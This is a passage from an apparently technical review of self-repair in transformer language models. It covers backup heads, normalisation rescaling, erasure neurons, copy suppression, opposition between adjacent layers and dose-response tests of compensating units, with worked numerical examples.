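Freezing shows that the selected heads contribute to the repair, but it is less useful for showing that they were the right heads to select. The eight heads with the highest gradient-based scores in the intact model include none of the documented backups, yet freezing them caused a loss of 1.36 logits. Freezing the heads whose outputs varied most closely with those of the name movers caused a loss of 1.97 logits.

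It is less clear what triggers the backup heads. Gupta and colleagues tested whether these heads read the name movers' output directly and write more when it is missing. In the Pythia models, they deleted that output only from what the backup heads read, while every other component still received it. The backup heads hardly changed, and some contributed slightly less, so they seem to respond to changes that the removal causes elsewhere in the computation. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that heads of this kind switch on at all, and argue that these heads oppose the name movers in the intact model too.

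Gong and colleagues also revisited whether the circuit is complete. They removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit, and defined incompleteness as the difference between the two drops in margin. The circuit's incompleteness was 0.47 without any backups and 0.30 with the documented backups. Adding the eight top-scoring heads to the circuit without backups lowered it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

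Low incompleteness doesn't guarantee that the added heads are the backups. The eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model, ranked without the subtraction, lowered incompleteness to 0.18, although only one of them is a documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore ran the comparison in reverse, removing the name movers plus the selected heads and checking how closely the result matched that of removing the name movers plus the documented backups.

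Conditional co-ablation did better on this test than ranking without the subtraction. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 logits with conditional co-ablation and 1.71 without the subtraction. Gong and colleagues call the 0.99 result a close match, but random heads differed by only 1.24, and 0.99 is large relative to the intact margin of 2.57. The match was better for the whole distribution of next-token probabilities. The KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

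### Other tasks and larger models

The evidence for backup heads is good for GPT-2 Small on this one task. Specific late heads contribute more when the name movers are removed, and blocking this change makes the model worse at the task. The list of eight backup heads is only approximate.

Tests with the same kind of sentence give similar results in larger models. When Gupta and colleagues held the compensating heads fixed in their six Pythia models, the margin fell by a further 0.10 to 0.84 logits. The drop was largest in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and showed no steady trend with model size.

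Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of GPT-2 Small heads, using three prompt templates for each, and froze each remaining head to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The conditional score correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the score only weakly predicts which individual heads do the repairing.

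They also tried the method on eight other models from six families, ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. Here the primary heads were induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads and the ten highest-scoring remaining heads, then measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated random sequences. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. The ratio of the damage ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

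This doesn't show that the ten heads are backups, because the test measures total damage, and a head that already mattered in the intact model would also score well. The large advantage that conditional co-ablation had over intact-model scores in GPT-2 Small also mostly disappears. Averaged over model families, ablating the heads it chose did 6.7 times as much damage as ablating randomly chosen heads, compared with 6.9 times for the best gradient-based score from the intact model. None of these eight models has a documented set of backup heads to check the rankings against.

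## Compensation through the final normalisation

Some self-repair happens without any head or MLP reacting. When an experimenter ablates a last-layer head in a Pythia model, no head or MLP can respond. If the final normalisation's divisor stayed fixed, the correct token's logit would change by exactly as much as the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the logit often falls by less, because removing the head also changes the divisor applied to the rest of the residual stream.

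### From the divisor to the logit

Let r be the final stream, S the divisor in the intact run, and L the vector that turns the normalised stream into the correct token's logit. Leaving out constant terms,

logit = (r · L) / S

Ablation changes the head's output by ΔH and the divisor to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (r · L + ΔH · L) / S′

Here r · L equals S × logit. Direct effects use the original divisor, so ΔH · L equals S × ΔDE. Substituting both and subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

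Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term rescales the original logit. The second is the head's lost contribution, also rescaled. If the divisor doesn't change, S/S′ is 1 and only the lost contribution remains.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the logit, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is 0.29, more than half the direct effect, although the outputs of all other components are unchanged. A 2% change has this much effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is thirty times the head's contribution.

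With the same ratio, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.2 would raise the logit by about 0.1, so a helpful head would look harmful. Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M, where zero-ablating a last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

This repair is crude because a smaller divisor multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, which widens the gaps between logits but can't change their order. If two logits are 10 apart, a factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the gap. If the ablation has already left a wrong token with a higher logit than the right one, the rescaling makes the model more confident in the wrong token.

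### Why ablation usually shortens the stream

The divisor is proportional to the stream's length, so S/S′ exceeds 1 when ablation makes the stream shorter. Write h for the head's output and q for the rest of the stream. The squared length of the intact stream is

|q + h|² = |q|² + 2 q · h + |h|²

Zero ablation removes the head's output and leaves only q, the rest of the stream. This shortens the stream unless the head's output pointed strongly against q. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another, which has its own length but probably doesn't point in the same direction as q.

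If q has length 100, h has length 10, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, the intact stream has length 102.5. Zero ablation reduces the length to 100, so the ratio of intact to ablated length is about 1.025. Replacing h with a vector of the same length perpendicular to q gives a length of 100.5 and a ratio of about 1.02.

Rushing and Nanda's explanation for the alignment is that when a head has a large direct effect, its output favors the correct token, and other components' outputs probably do too. The compensation should therefore be strongest on exactly the tokens where a head seems most important.

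They measured the ratio for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of a million tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages don't describe heads in general. The difference between methods also varies by head. In GPT-2 Small, all three methods gave similar ratios for one last-layer head, but zero ablation changed the divisor much more than the other two did for another.

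Rushing and Nanda isolated the divisor's effect for heads in earlier layers by ablating each head while holding all later outputs fixed. They did this once with the divisor also fixed and once with it free to change. Letting only the divisor change recovered a significant part of the lost logit.

### The divisor in ordinary runs

Language models also control their confidence through the divisor when nobody intervenes on their activations. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP. These neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. They increase the norm of the residual stream while adding almost nothing directly to any particular logit. The larger divisor then shrinks all the logits, which spreads the model's probability over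 more tokens.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, with the divisor either free to change or held fixed. Fixing it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the model's loss but made no significant difference for the random ones. Baroni and colleagues ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by over 3%. In the version of the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

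Rescaling after a deletion can also do harm. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that zeroed four unusually large entries in the input to each full-attention layer. The divisor there belongs to the attention layer's own normalisation, not to the final one. In a 340-million-parameter model, the average score on four tasks fell from 28.91% to 4.49% with the new divisor but only to 15.23% with the old one, so rescaling added to the damage. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, rescaling reduced the damage, and the score was 28.91% with the new divisor and 22.27% with the old one.

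### How much of self-repair this explains

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30% of self-repair. They summed the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs, subtracted this from total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They then expressed the remainder as a capped percentage of the ablated head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect was largest.

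The 30% is therefore a share of the direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda also describe it as a share of the repair. These shares can differ a lot. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, total self-repair is 0.3 and normalisation supplies 0.15, then normalisation offsets 30% of the direct effect but supplies half of the repair. The cap also affects the figure, because on many tokens normalisation's part was larger than the whole direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism is important, not as a precise measurement.

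Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller figure. They studied one or two neurons that carry a model's verdict on whether a statement is true or false. They set these neurons' activations to values from the opposite kind of statement, or to more extreme values, and measured how much other units' contributions to the verdict changed. They also recorded the stream's length on 50 pairs of statements in each of three model families.

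Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because some units switched from opposition to support. Rescaling alone would multiply each unit's old contribution by S/S′, which is positive and so can't change its sign. At the strongest setting, a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B went from −2.86 to +4.08 on true statements, a change of 6.94. The ratio was 0.89, so rescaling alone would have moved the neuron's contribution only to about −2.55. This shift is 4.5% of the change, the largest share in the audit. When the replacement was the value from the opposite statement, the share was at most 0.6%. In half of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution away from its observed new value.

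Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 Small's three name movers and reran the model with every LayerNorm divisor fixed at its value in the intact model. The conditional co-ablation scores of the documented backup heads still grew 81% as much as they did with the divisors free to change, so the changing divisors had supplied about a fifth of the growth. For the other heads, average growth fell from roughly zero to clearly negative. The changing divisors had been inflating the apparent importance of these unrelated heads, so fixing the divisors made the backups easier to find.

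| Source | Intervention | What the share refers to | Normalisation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample-ablating single heads | The head's direct effect, capped | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Zeroing three name movers | Growth in the backups' scores | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping or overshooting a neuron's value | Change in one unit's contribution | At most 4.5% |

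These figures are consistent. Deleting a head usually shortens the stream, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing a neuron's value with a large enough one lengthens it, as happened at the strongest setting in Qwen. They say their audit does not apply to deletions, for which they still recommend holding the divisor fixed.

The effect of rescaling also depends on what is measured. At a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.30, while a unit's contribution of −2 changes by only 0.04. Ahmad and colleagues isolate one unit's contribution by comparing two runs with nearly the same divisor, so the rescaling of everything else mostly cancels out. Their result is good evidence that the units they studied really respond, but we can infer little from it about how much of a deleted head's missing effect comes from normalisation.

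An experimenter who wants to know whether other components react should fix the divisor, or at least avoid zero ablation, as Rushing and Nanda advise. But the divisor is part of the model, so it should be free to change when the experimenter is measuring how well the model works without a head. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but they came to see the part of the repair due to the divisor as a side effect of how ablation changes the stream's length.

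### Dilution by an added vector

Steering usually makes the stream longer. Suppose the stream has length 100 and an experimenter adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + 50²), or about 111.8. After normalisation, everything that was already in the stream is 100/111.8, or about 0.894, of the size it would have been without steering.

A vector half as long as the stream is within the range that researchers test. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the vector's length as a fraction of the stream's and tries values from 0 to 1. It uses a fraction because stream lengths vary so much between layers and models that a fixed strength could be negligible in one and overwhelming in another.

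If the experimenter adds the vector just before the final normalisation, the same formula applies with S/S′ = 0.894. A token with a logit of 15 loses 1.58. If the vector would have added 2 to that logit under the old divisor, it now adds 1.79, so the logit rises by only 0.2. No component has reacted to the vector, although the small rise may look like resistance by the model. The logit of a rival token that the vector doesn't promote falls from 12 to 10.7, so the gap between the two tokens still grows from 3 to about 4.5.

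This is dilution, whereas correction would require a later component to write against the vector. For example, a later layer that wrote −20 along the vector's direction would reduce the vector's component in the stream from 50 to 30. Dilution leaves that component at 50 and its proportion to the rest of the stream unchanged, so an experimenter can distinguish the two by measuring the stream before normalisation. The reversals that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighboring layers are correction in this sense, because the layers' outputs point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2.

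Dilution isn't limited to the end of the model. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 apply RMSNorm before every attention layer and MLP, and *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that this removes any change in length before the layer reads the stream. Only the copy that the layer reads is rescaled, and the stream itself keeps the full vector. Making the vector longer therefore has diminishing returns:

| Length added to a stream of 100 | Rest of the stream multiplied by | Vector's length as a fraction of the total |
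|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 200 | 0.447 | 0.894 |

These figures assume that the added vector is at right angles to the stream. A vector that points partly against the stream can shorten it, so that normalisation amplifies the original contents. For example, a vector of length 50 with a cosine of −0.5 to the stream reduces the total length from 100 to 86.6, which makes the original contents about 15% larger after normalisation.

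The stream's length still matters after steering, even though each layer normalises what it reads. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) turned the stream toward a concept direction in seven models and varied its length separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. At the strongest setting, making the steered stream 20% longer than the original improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Measures of the steered behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

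Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer residual stream vector leaves more room for information other than the concept. But lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the proportions within it, so the next layer receives the same normalised vector and produces the same output. The length can matter only when the model adds that output to the stream, because the same output changes the direction of a longer vector less.

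## Later layers that erase earlier output

A later component can erase an earlier component's output by writing a vector that partly cancels it. This is more selective than dilution, which shrinks everything in the residual stream by the same factor. Erasure happens in the intact model, and it changes the results of ablating the earlier component.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and a later MLP responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.6, for a net gain of 0.4. When an experimenter zeroes the head, the MLP's response disappears too, so the logit falls by 0.4. The head's direct effect was 1.0, so the formula gives 0.6 of self-repair, even though no component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

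They count a case as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component causes both the +1.0 and the −0.6, removing the head leaves the −0.6 in place and there is no self-repair:

| Run | Head | MLP | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Head zeroed, MLP was responding to it | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Head zeroed, MLP was responding to something else | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

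Backup heads compensate for an ablated head, so a small drop in the logit understates what the head contributed in the intact model. Under erasure, the drop of 0.4 is the net amount that the head and the later layers' response to it added in the intact model, and the direct effect of 1.0 overstates this net contribution.

A later component that suppresses a token may be cancelling a specific signal, or it may be lowering the model's confidence by suppressing whichever token is ahead, regardless of what promoted it. Ablating the earlier head that promotes the token weakens both kinds of suppression, so measuring the amount of self-repair isn't enough to distinguish them. One also has to know what the later component reads and which tokens it suppresses.

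### Late MLPs that lower the likeliest token

McGrath and colleagues found that many late MLPs in the Chinchilla model suppress the top-ranked token less when an attention layer is ablated. On the example prompts, the pattern of MLP contributions across the layers kept nearly the same shape after the ablation, so the same MLPs still suppressed the token, but more weakly. The runs differed only in the ablated layer's output, so the suppression must depend on that output, directly or through other layers.

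McGrath and colleagues suggest that these MLPs manage the residual stream's memory by clearing out what attention layers wrote. But they tracked only one token per prompt, so they couldn't tell whether an MLP was cancelling the attention layer's output or restraining any confident prediction. Either kind of MLP would lower that token's score, and would lower it less after the ablation. The researchers leave open what the erasing components respond to and whether tracking more tokens would show that these components recalibrate the prediction.

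The choice of prompts slightly favors the second reading. The model could complete these facts correctly, so the MLPs were pushing down right answers. Error removal doesn't explain this well, but a model that is sometimes wrong can lower its training loss by making less confident predictions.

A neuron in an MLP that erases earlier output may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because it responds to the model's own intermediate results.

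### Anti-erasure neurons

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. For each of these tokens, they picked the neuron that repaired the most. On most of the tokens, that neuron directly lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation.

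Picking the neuron with the largest rise guarantees a rise, but not a negative starting value. A backup neuron, which would go from zero to a positive value, could also have had the largest rise. The negative starting values are therefore evidence of erasure. On the same tokens, the MLP as a whole usually added to the correct token's logit, so measurements of whole layers can't show that a few neurons were erasing earlier output.

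Rushing and Nanda then ablated one late head in each of four models, using the tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. They ranked the last MLP's neurons by how much of the lost effect each one compensated for. In Llama-7B, the top neuron compensated for 10% of the direct effect on over 40% of these tokens. If the layer's 11,008 neurons compensated for the whole effect in equal shares, each would account for less than 0.01%.

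The top few neurons could often account for nearly all of a layer's repair, even though many other neurons changed too. Suppose five neurons raise the logit by 0.5 and several hundred others change by small amounts that add up to −0.2. The layer repairs 0.3, so the five neurons seem to explain 167% of the repair. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons hardly change and that the other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel. When they summed the absolute values of the changes in Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for only about half of the total.

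Not all of the repair was anti-erasure, either. In three of the models, the top repairing neurons mostly had negative direct effects in the intact run, but in Llama-7B only the top one typically did.

The neurons also differ between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired head 10.11 most on each token, no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists, although the same ones often recurred within a prompt. They suggest a link to suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens. A neuron that lowered confidence in general should appear regardless of the text's subject, so this variation suggests that the neurons respond to specific signals. The evidence is indirect because nobody identified what those signals are. The method would also miss some neurons that do lower confidence, such as entropy neurons, because they have almost no direct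 effect.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers, reads and what it lowers. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a word that has already occurred, in this case "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

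An attention head's weights form two circuits. The attention (QK) circuit sets how strongly the current position attends to each earlier token, and the output (OV) circuit sets what the head writes after attending to a token. McDougall and colleagues used the weights to test both circuits across the whole vocabulary.

For the attention circuit, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the stream at the current position held only a prediction of that token. They compared the attention scores of all possible earlier tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token got the highest score. The match was much weaker when they used the current token's embedded form as the query. This suggests that the head doesn't simply attend to tokens that resemble the current one, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and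 unembedding.

The output circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. In a calculation where the head attended to a single token, that token was among the ten whose logits fell the most in 84.70% of cases. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, this happened 78.24% of the time.

To test how much of the head's behavior this explains, they replaced everything else it does with averages. They let the head attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and for each of those tokens they kept only the part of the output that lowered the model's prediction of it. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original's effect, measured by how far the model's predictions moved (KL divergence) compared with mean-ablating the head.

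The mechanism explains why the negative name movers suppress "Mary" less once the name movers are gone, since the prediction they respond to is then weaker. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's contribution to the margin before the ablation, x, and after it, y, and defined its share of the repair as

share = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

The shares of heads 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%.

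Backup heads supply much of the rest, and they work in the opposite way:

| Kind of head | When the name movers promote "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit |

Removing the name movers reverses the middle column, and for both kinds of head this raises the margin.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. After head 10.7 weakens the prediction of a token, head 11.10 has less to suppress. If an experimenter removes head 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses more. In this case the repair lowers the token's logit, as the removed head did.

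The later heads respond to more than the name movers' prediction of "Mary", which is the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding direction for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested this by editing the later heads' queries to reflect changes in that output, including either only the part along this direction or everything except that part. Most backup heads hardly depended on the direction, and the negative heads depended on it only partly.

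In copy suppression, head 10.7 makes tokens less likely if the model is predicting them and they already occur in the text. Most heads concentrate the model's predictions, but 10.7 spreads them out, and removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident overall. McDougall and colleagues don't know whether the head forms because better calibration lowers the training loss, or because it stops naive repetition and improves calibration as a by-product.

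The behavior also occurs outside sentences about names. Head 10.7 suppressed the continuation of repeated random sequences more than any other head in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the attention test identified two of the three heads that most reduce the prediction of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker instances in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout. They did not work out the mechanism in these other models.

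### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

Searches based on logits find erasure mainly in late layers. Patrawala and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025, expanded in 2026) compared what layers add to the residual stream without converting it to logits. For each token, they combined each layer's attention and MLP outputs and computed the cosine similarity between the results for every pair of layers. They then averaged the similarities over about 100,000 tokens.

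In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of adjacent layers had negative cosine similarity, typically between −0.15 and −0.3 and sometimes as low as −0.4. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. Patrawala and colleagues call this pattern the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. They did not find it in GPT-2 or Phi, and suggest that the dropout in those architectures may be the reason. GPT-2 does have copy suppression, so the two must be different mechanisms.

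A cosine of −0.2 is a modest reversal. If two adjacent layers each write a vector of length 10, the second cancels 2 units of the first, and most of what it writes points in other directions. But a cosine of −0.2 is very unlikely by chance, because the cosine of two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Layers write in a narrower range of directions than random vectors do, so Patrawala and colleagues also paired adjacent layers' outputs from different tokens. The average cosine was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the opposition depends on what the previous layer wrote at that token.

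Normalisation might explain the pattern, because it removes information about the residual stream's length from each layer's input. A layer could therefore write too much, and the next layer would remove some of it. But the pattern is also strong in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise each layer's output in addition to, or instead of, its input. It also depends on training, not just architecture. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that.

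To test for a causal link, the researchers changed how much of layer i's output reached layer i+1, from none to twice the normal amount. The opposition grew almost linearly with the amount. When none reached layer i+1, the cosine became positive in some layers, especially early ones, so layer i+1 wrote partly in the direction of the missing output. That resembles true repair more than released erasure, which would only bring the opposition to zero. Patrawala and colleagues warn that these interventions put the model in states it never normally reaches, and that a separate mechanism may be responsible.

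### Corrected and promoted directions

The next layer could be shrinking the whole of the previous layer's output or removing only parts of it. To find out, Patrawala and colleagues computed the layer's Jacobian J, the matrix that gives its response to a small change in its input. If the input changes by Δ, the output changes by about JΔ. The response opposes the change when Δ · JΔ is negative. This product stays the same if one replaces J with its symmetric part,

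J̄ = (J + Jᵀ) / 2

The eigenvectors of J̄ are directions at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue λ. When the input moves by one unit along such a direction, the layer writes λ units along it. The stream keeps the original unit as well, so 1 + λ remains:

| λ | Left of each unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Full reversal |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | Partial reversal |
| 0 | 1 | Untouched |
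| 0.5 | 1.5 | Promoted |

For 50 cases in which adjacent layers opposed each other, the researchers took the 50 eigenvectors that contributed most to the previous layer's output. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, compared with around 0 in 50 cases without opposition. Uniform shrinking would have produced one cluster, so the later layer seems to reverse some directions almost completely and strengthen others.

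The 50 directions cover only a little over 15% of the variance of the previous layer's output. The Jacobian describes small changes, and it was off by about 5% for changes of up to a tenth of that output. Some of the opposition may be indiscriminate, because about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. However, a negative eigenvalue close to zero has little effect. The conference abstract by Patrawala and colleagues calls the corrected subspace small, while the longer text describes the promoted subspace as the smaller of the two.

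Patrawala and colleagues explain the pattern with their "propose-and-reject hypothesis", in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the earlier digits to keep only "million".

Some of the researchers' observations fit this hypothesis. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, had the most corrections. A line break averaged 12.4 corrections, while the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. The token that marks the start of a text, which has no context, had none. Tokens had about one more correction for each additional 1,000 tokens of context. But the researchers did not test the hypothesis directly, and nobody has shown that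 the reversed directions correspond to wrong candidates.

Lowering confidence is a poor explanation for this erasure, which is strongest in the first two-thirds of the model, mostly before a definite prediction has formed. The next layer responds to what the previous layer wrote rather than to the leading token, so the target is specific, even though its meaning is unknown.

### The argument about weak steering

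A steering vector enters the same stream, so later layers might remove it as they do earlier output. In the conference abstract, Patrawala and colleagues say that this mechanism helps explain why feature-based steering fails at low strength. In the longer text, they say more cautiously that a steering vector may have to exceed the next layer's capacity for correction. They point to earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which effective steering required setting features at up to ten times their highest observed value. In their own scaling test, the opposition began to weaken once the previous layer's output was about two to three times its normal size.

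How the correction grows with the strength of the added vector determines whether there is a threshold below which steering fails. Suppose the next layer removes 60% of whatever an experimenter adds. A vector of strength 1 leaves 0.4 and a vector of strength 10 leaves 4, so weak steering has less effect but doesn't fail. Now suppose the next layer removes everything up to a limit of 2. A vector of strength 10 leaves 8, but vectors of strength 1 and 2 leave nothing, so steering fails at any strength up to 2.

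The response is nearly linear up to twice the normal size, which looks more like the first case. It weakens beyond that, which suggests a limit, but normalisation alone would produce one. As the added vector grows, it makes up nearly all of the normalised input, so the layer's output stops changing.

Patrawala and colleagues amplified a layer's own output, which isn't the same as adding a steering vector. Their Jacobian analysis implies that a vector along a direction with an eigenvalue of −1 would nearly vanish in the next layer, while one along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 would grow by half. They propose using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer leaves unchanged, but they ran no steering experiments. Comparing weak steering in Llama 3 with weak steering in GPT-2 or Phi, where adjacent layers don't show this opposition, would test their argument.

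## Recruited repair or a standing opposition

Two kinds of component would give the same result when a researcher deletes a signal. One contributes nothing while the signal is present and starts contributing once it is gone. The other opposes the signal from the start, but less as the signal weakens. In both cases the component's contribution rises after the deletion, so the model loses less than the signal's direct effects would suggest.

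Deleting a signal can't distinguish recruited repair from a standing opposition, because it compares only two states of the model. Weakening the signal in steps might distinguish them. Suppose deleting the signal raises a unit's contribution by 1. If the unit responds in proportion, halving the signal raises the contribution by 0.5, and the measurements fall on a line. If the unit switches on only when the signal is nearly gone, halving the signal doesn't change the contribution, and the measurements show a bend.

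Ahmad and colleagues ran this test and found lines. They conclude that self-repair comes from couplings that exist before any ablation, and that deleting a component reveals them.

### The true/false experiment

They used four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the final fact, as in "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Paris". They kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

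In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Setting these core neurons to their values on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57%. The activation of these neurons is the signal that Ahmad and colleagues weakened.

To find units that might react, they then chose neurons and parts of attention heads whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". They fixed the list before running any doses. Of these units, 81 come after a core neuron and can respond to it.

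They set the strength of the core's signal on their dose scale, which runs from +1 (untouched) through 0 (the midpoint m) to −1 (the partner's value). For a dose of λ, the experimenter sets the core to

activation = m − λΔ/2

where Δ is the partner's value minus the original. If the core's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a dose of +½ sets it to 3.5 on the true statement and 2.5 on the false one. At dose 0 it is 3 on both.

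Measuring one unit at one dose takes a second intervention inside the first:

1. Run the partner statement with its core at dose λ, and save the unit's activation.
2. Run the original statement with its core at dose λ, and record the margin.
3. Repeat step 2, but replace the unit's activation with the saved one.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 2.

The result, E, is the unit's contribution to the right verdict at that dose. A negative E means the unit works against the right verdict. The core has the same value in steps 2 and 3, so its own effect on the margin cancels. E also includes the unit's effects through later layers, which a direct effect would leave out.

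Ahmad and colleagues propose that E follows an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E = own + γλ

At dose 0 the core is the same on both statements, so it carries no information about which one is true. The unit's remaining contribution, written own, must depend on information from elsewhere in the model. The slope γ measures how much the unit's contribution depends on the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. If the slope is positive, the unit is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens. Each unit has one slope and two values of own, one for true statements and one for false.

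### Where ordinary ablations fall

The usual ablations of the core fall at these doses:

| Ablation | Dose | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2m/Δ | Neutral only if the midpoint m is zero |
| Mean, with average ā | 2(m − ā)/Δ | Averages 0 for a balanced reference set, but varies by pair |
| Resample, same task | Depends on the text drawn | Near +1 for a text of the same class, near −1 for the opposite class |
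| Resample, general text with average b | 2(m − b)/Δ on average | Much like zero ablation with added noise, if b is near zero |

Dividing by Δ produces extreme doses when the core's activation barely differs between the two statements. Suppose the activation is 3.1 on a true statement and 2.9 on its partner, and the average over the reference set is 3.2. Mean ablation then gives the true statement a dose of 2 × (3 − 3.2) / (−0.2) = +2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to remove. In the true/false data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1. For two of GPT-2 Small's name movers, the typical dose was close to 0, but doses fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6.

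### One neuron by hand

Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5 lowers the logit of "false". On true statements its fitted own value is −1.779 and its slope is −1.162. At dose +1 the law therefore gives −1.779 − 1.162 = −2.94. The other doses follow in the same way:

| Dose | E from the line | E measured |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| −1 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| −3 | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| −5 | 4.03 | 3.95 |
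| −7 | 6.36 | 4.08 |

The neuron opposes the right verdict in the intact model, and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens and reverses. But only 1.16 of the 2.94 in opposition depends on the core. The other 1.78 would remain if the core carried no signal, so most of the opposition is a response to something else. Across the 47 units for which Ahmad and colleagues could calculate the share that depended on the core, the median was 39%.

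Within the natural range, this neuron never supports the verdict. Its line crosses zero at a dose of −1.53, where the core favors the wrong answer more strongly than it does on the partner statement. Of the 53 units whose crossing point was located, 32 crossed beyond −1. So the most striking result, that units that opposed the verdict switch to supporting it, depends largely on doses that ordinary statements don't produce.

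The line also stops fitting past −1. Between −1 and −3, the neuron's contribution rises faster than the line predicts, and past −5 it hardly rises at all. Most other units also deviate from their lines past −1, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

### How well the lines fit

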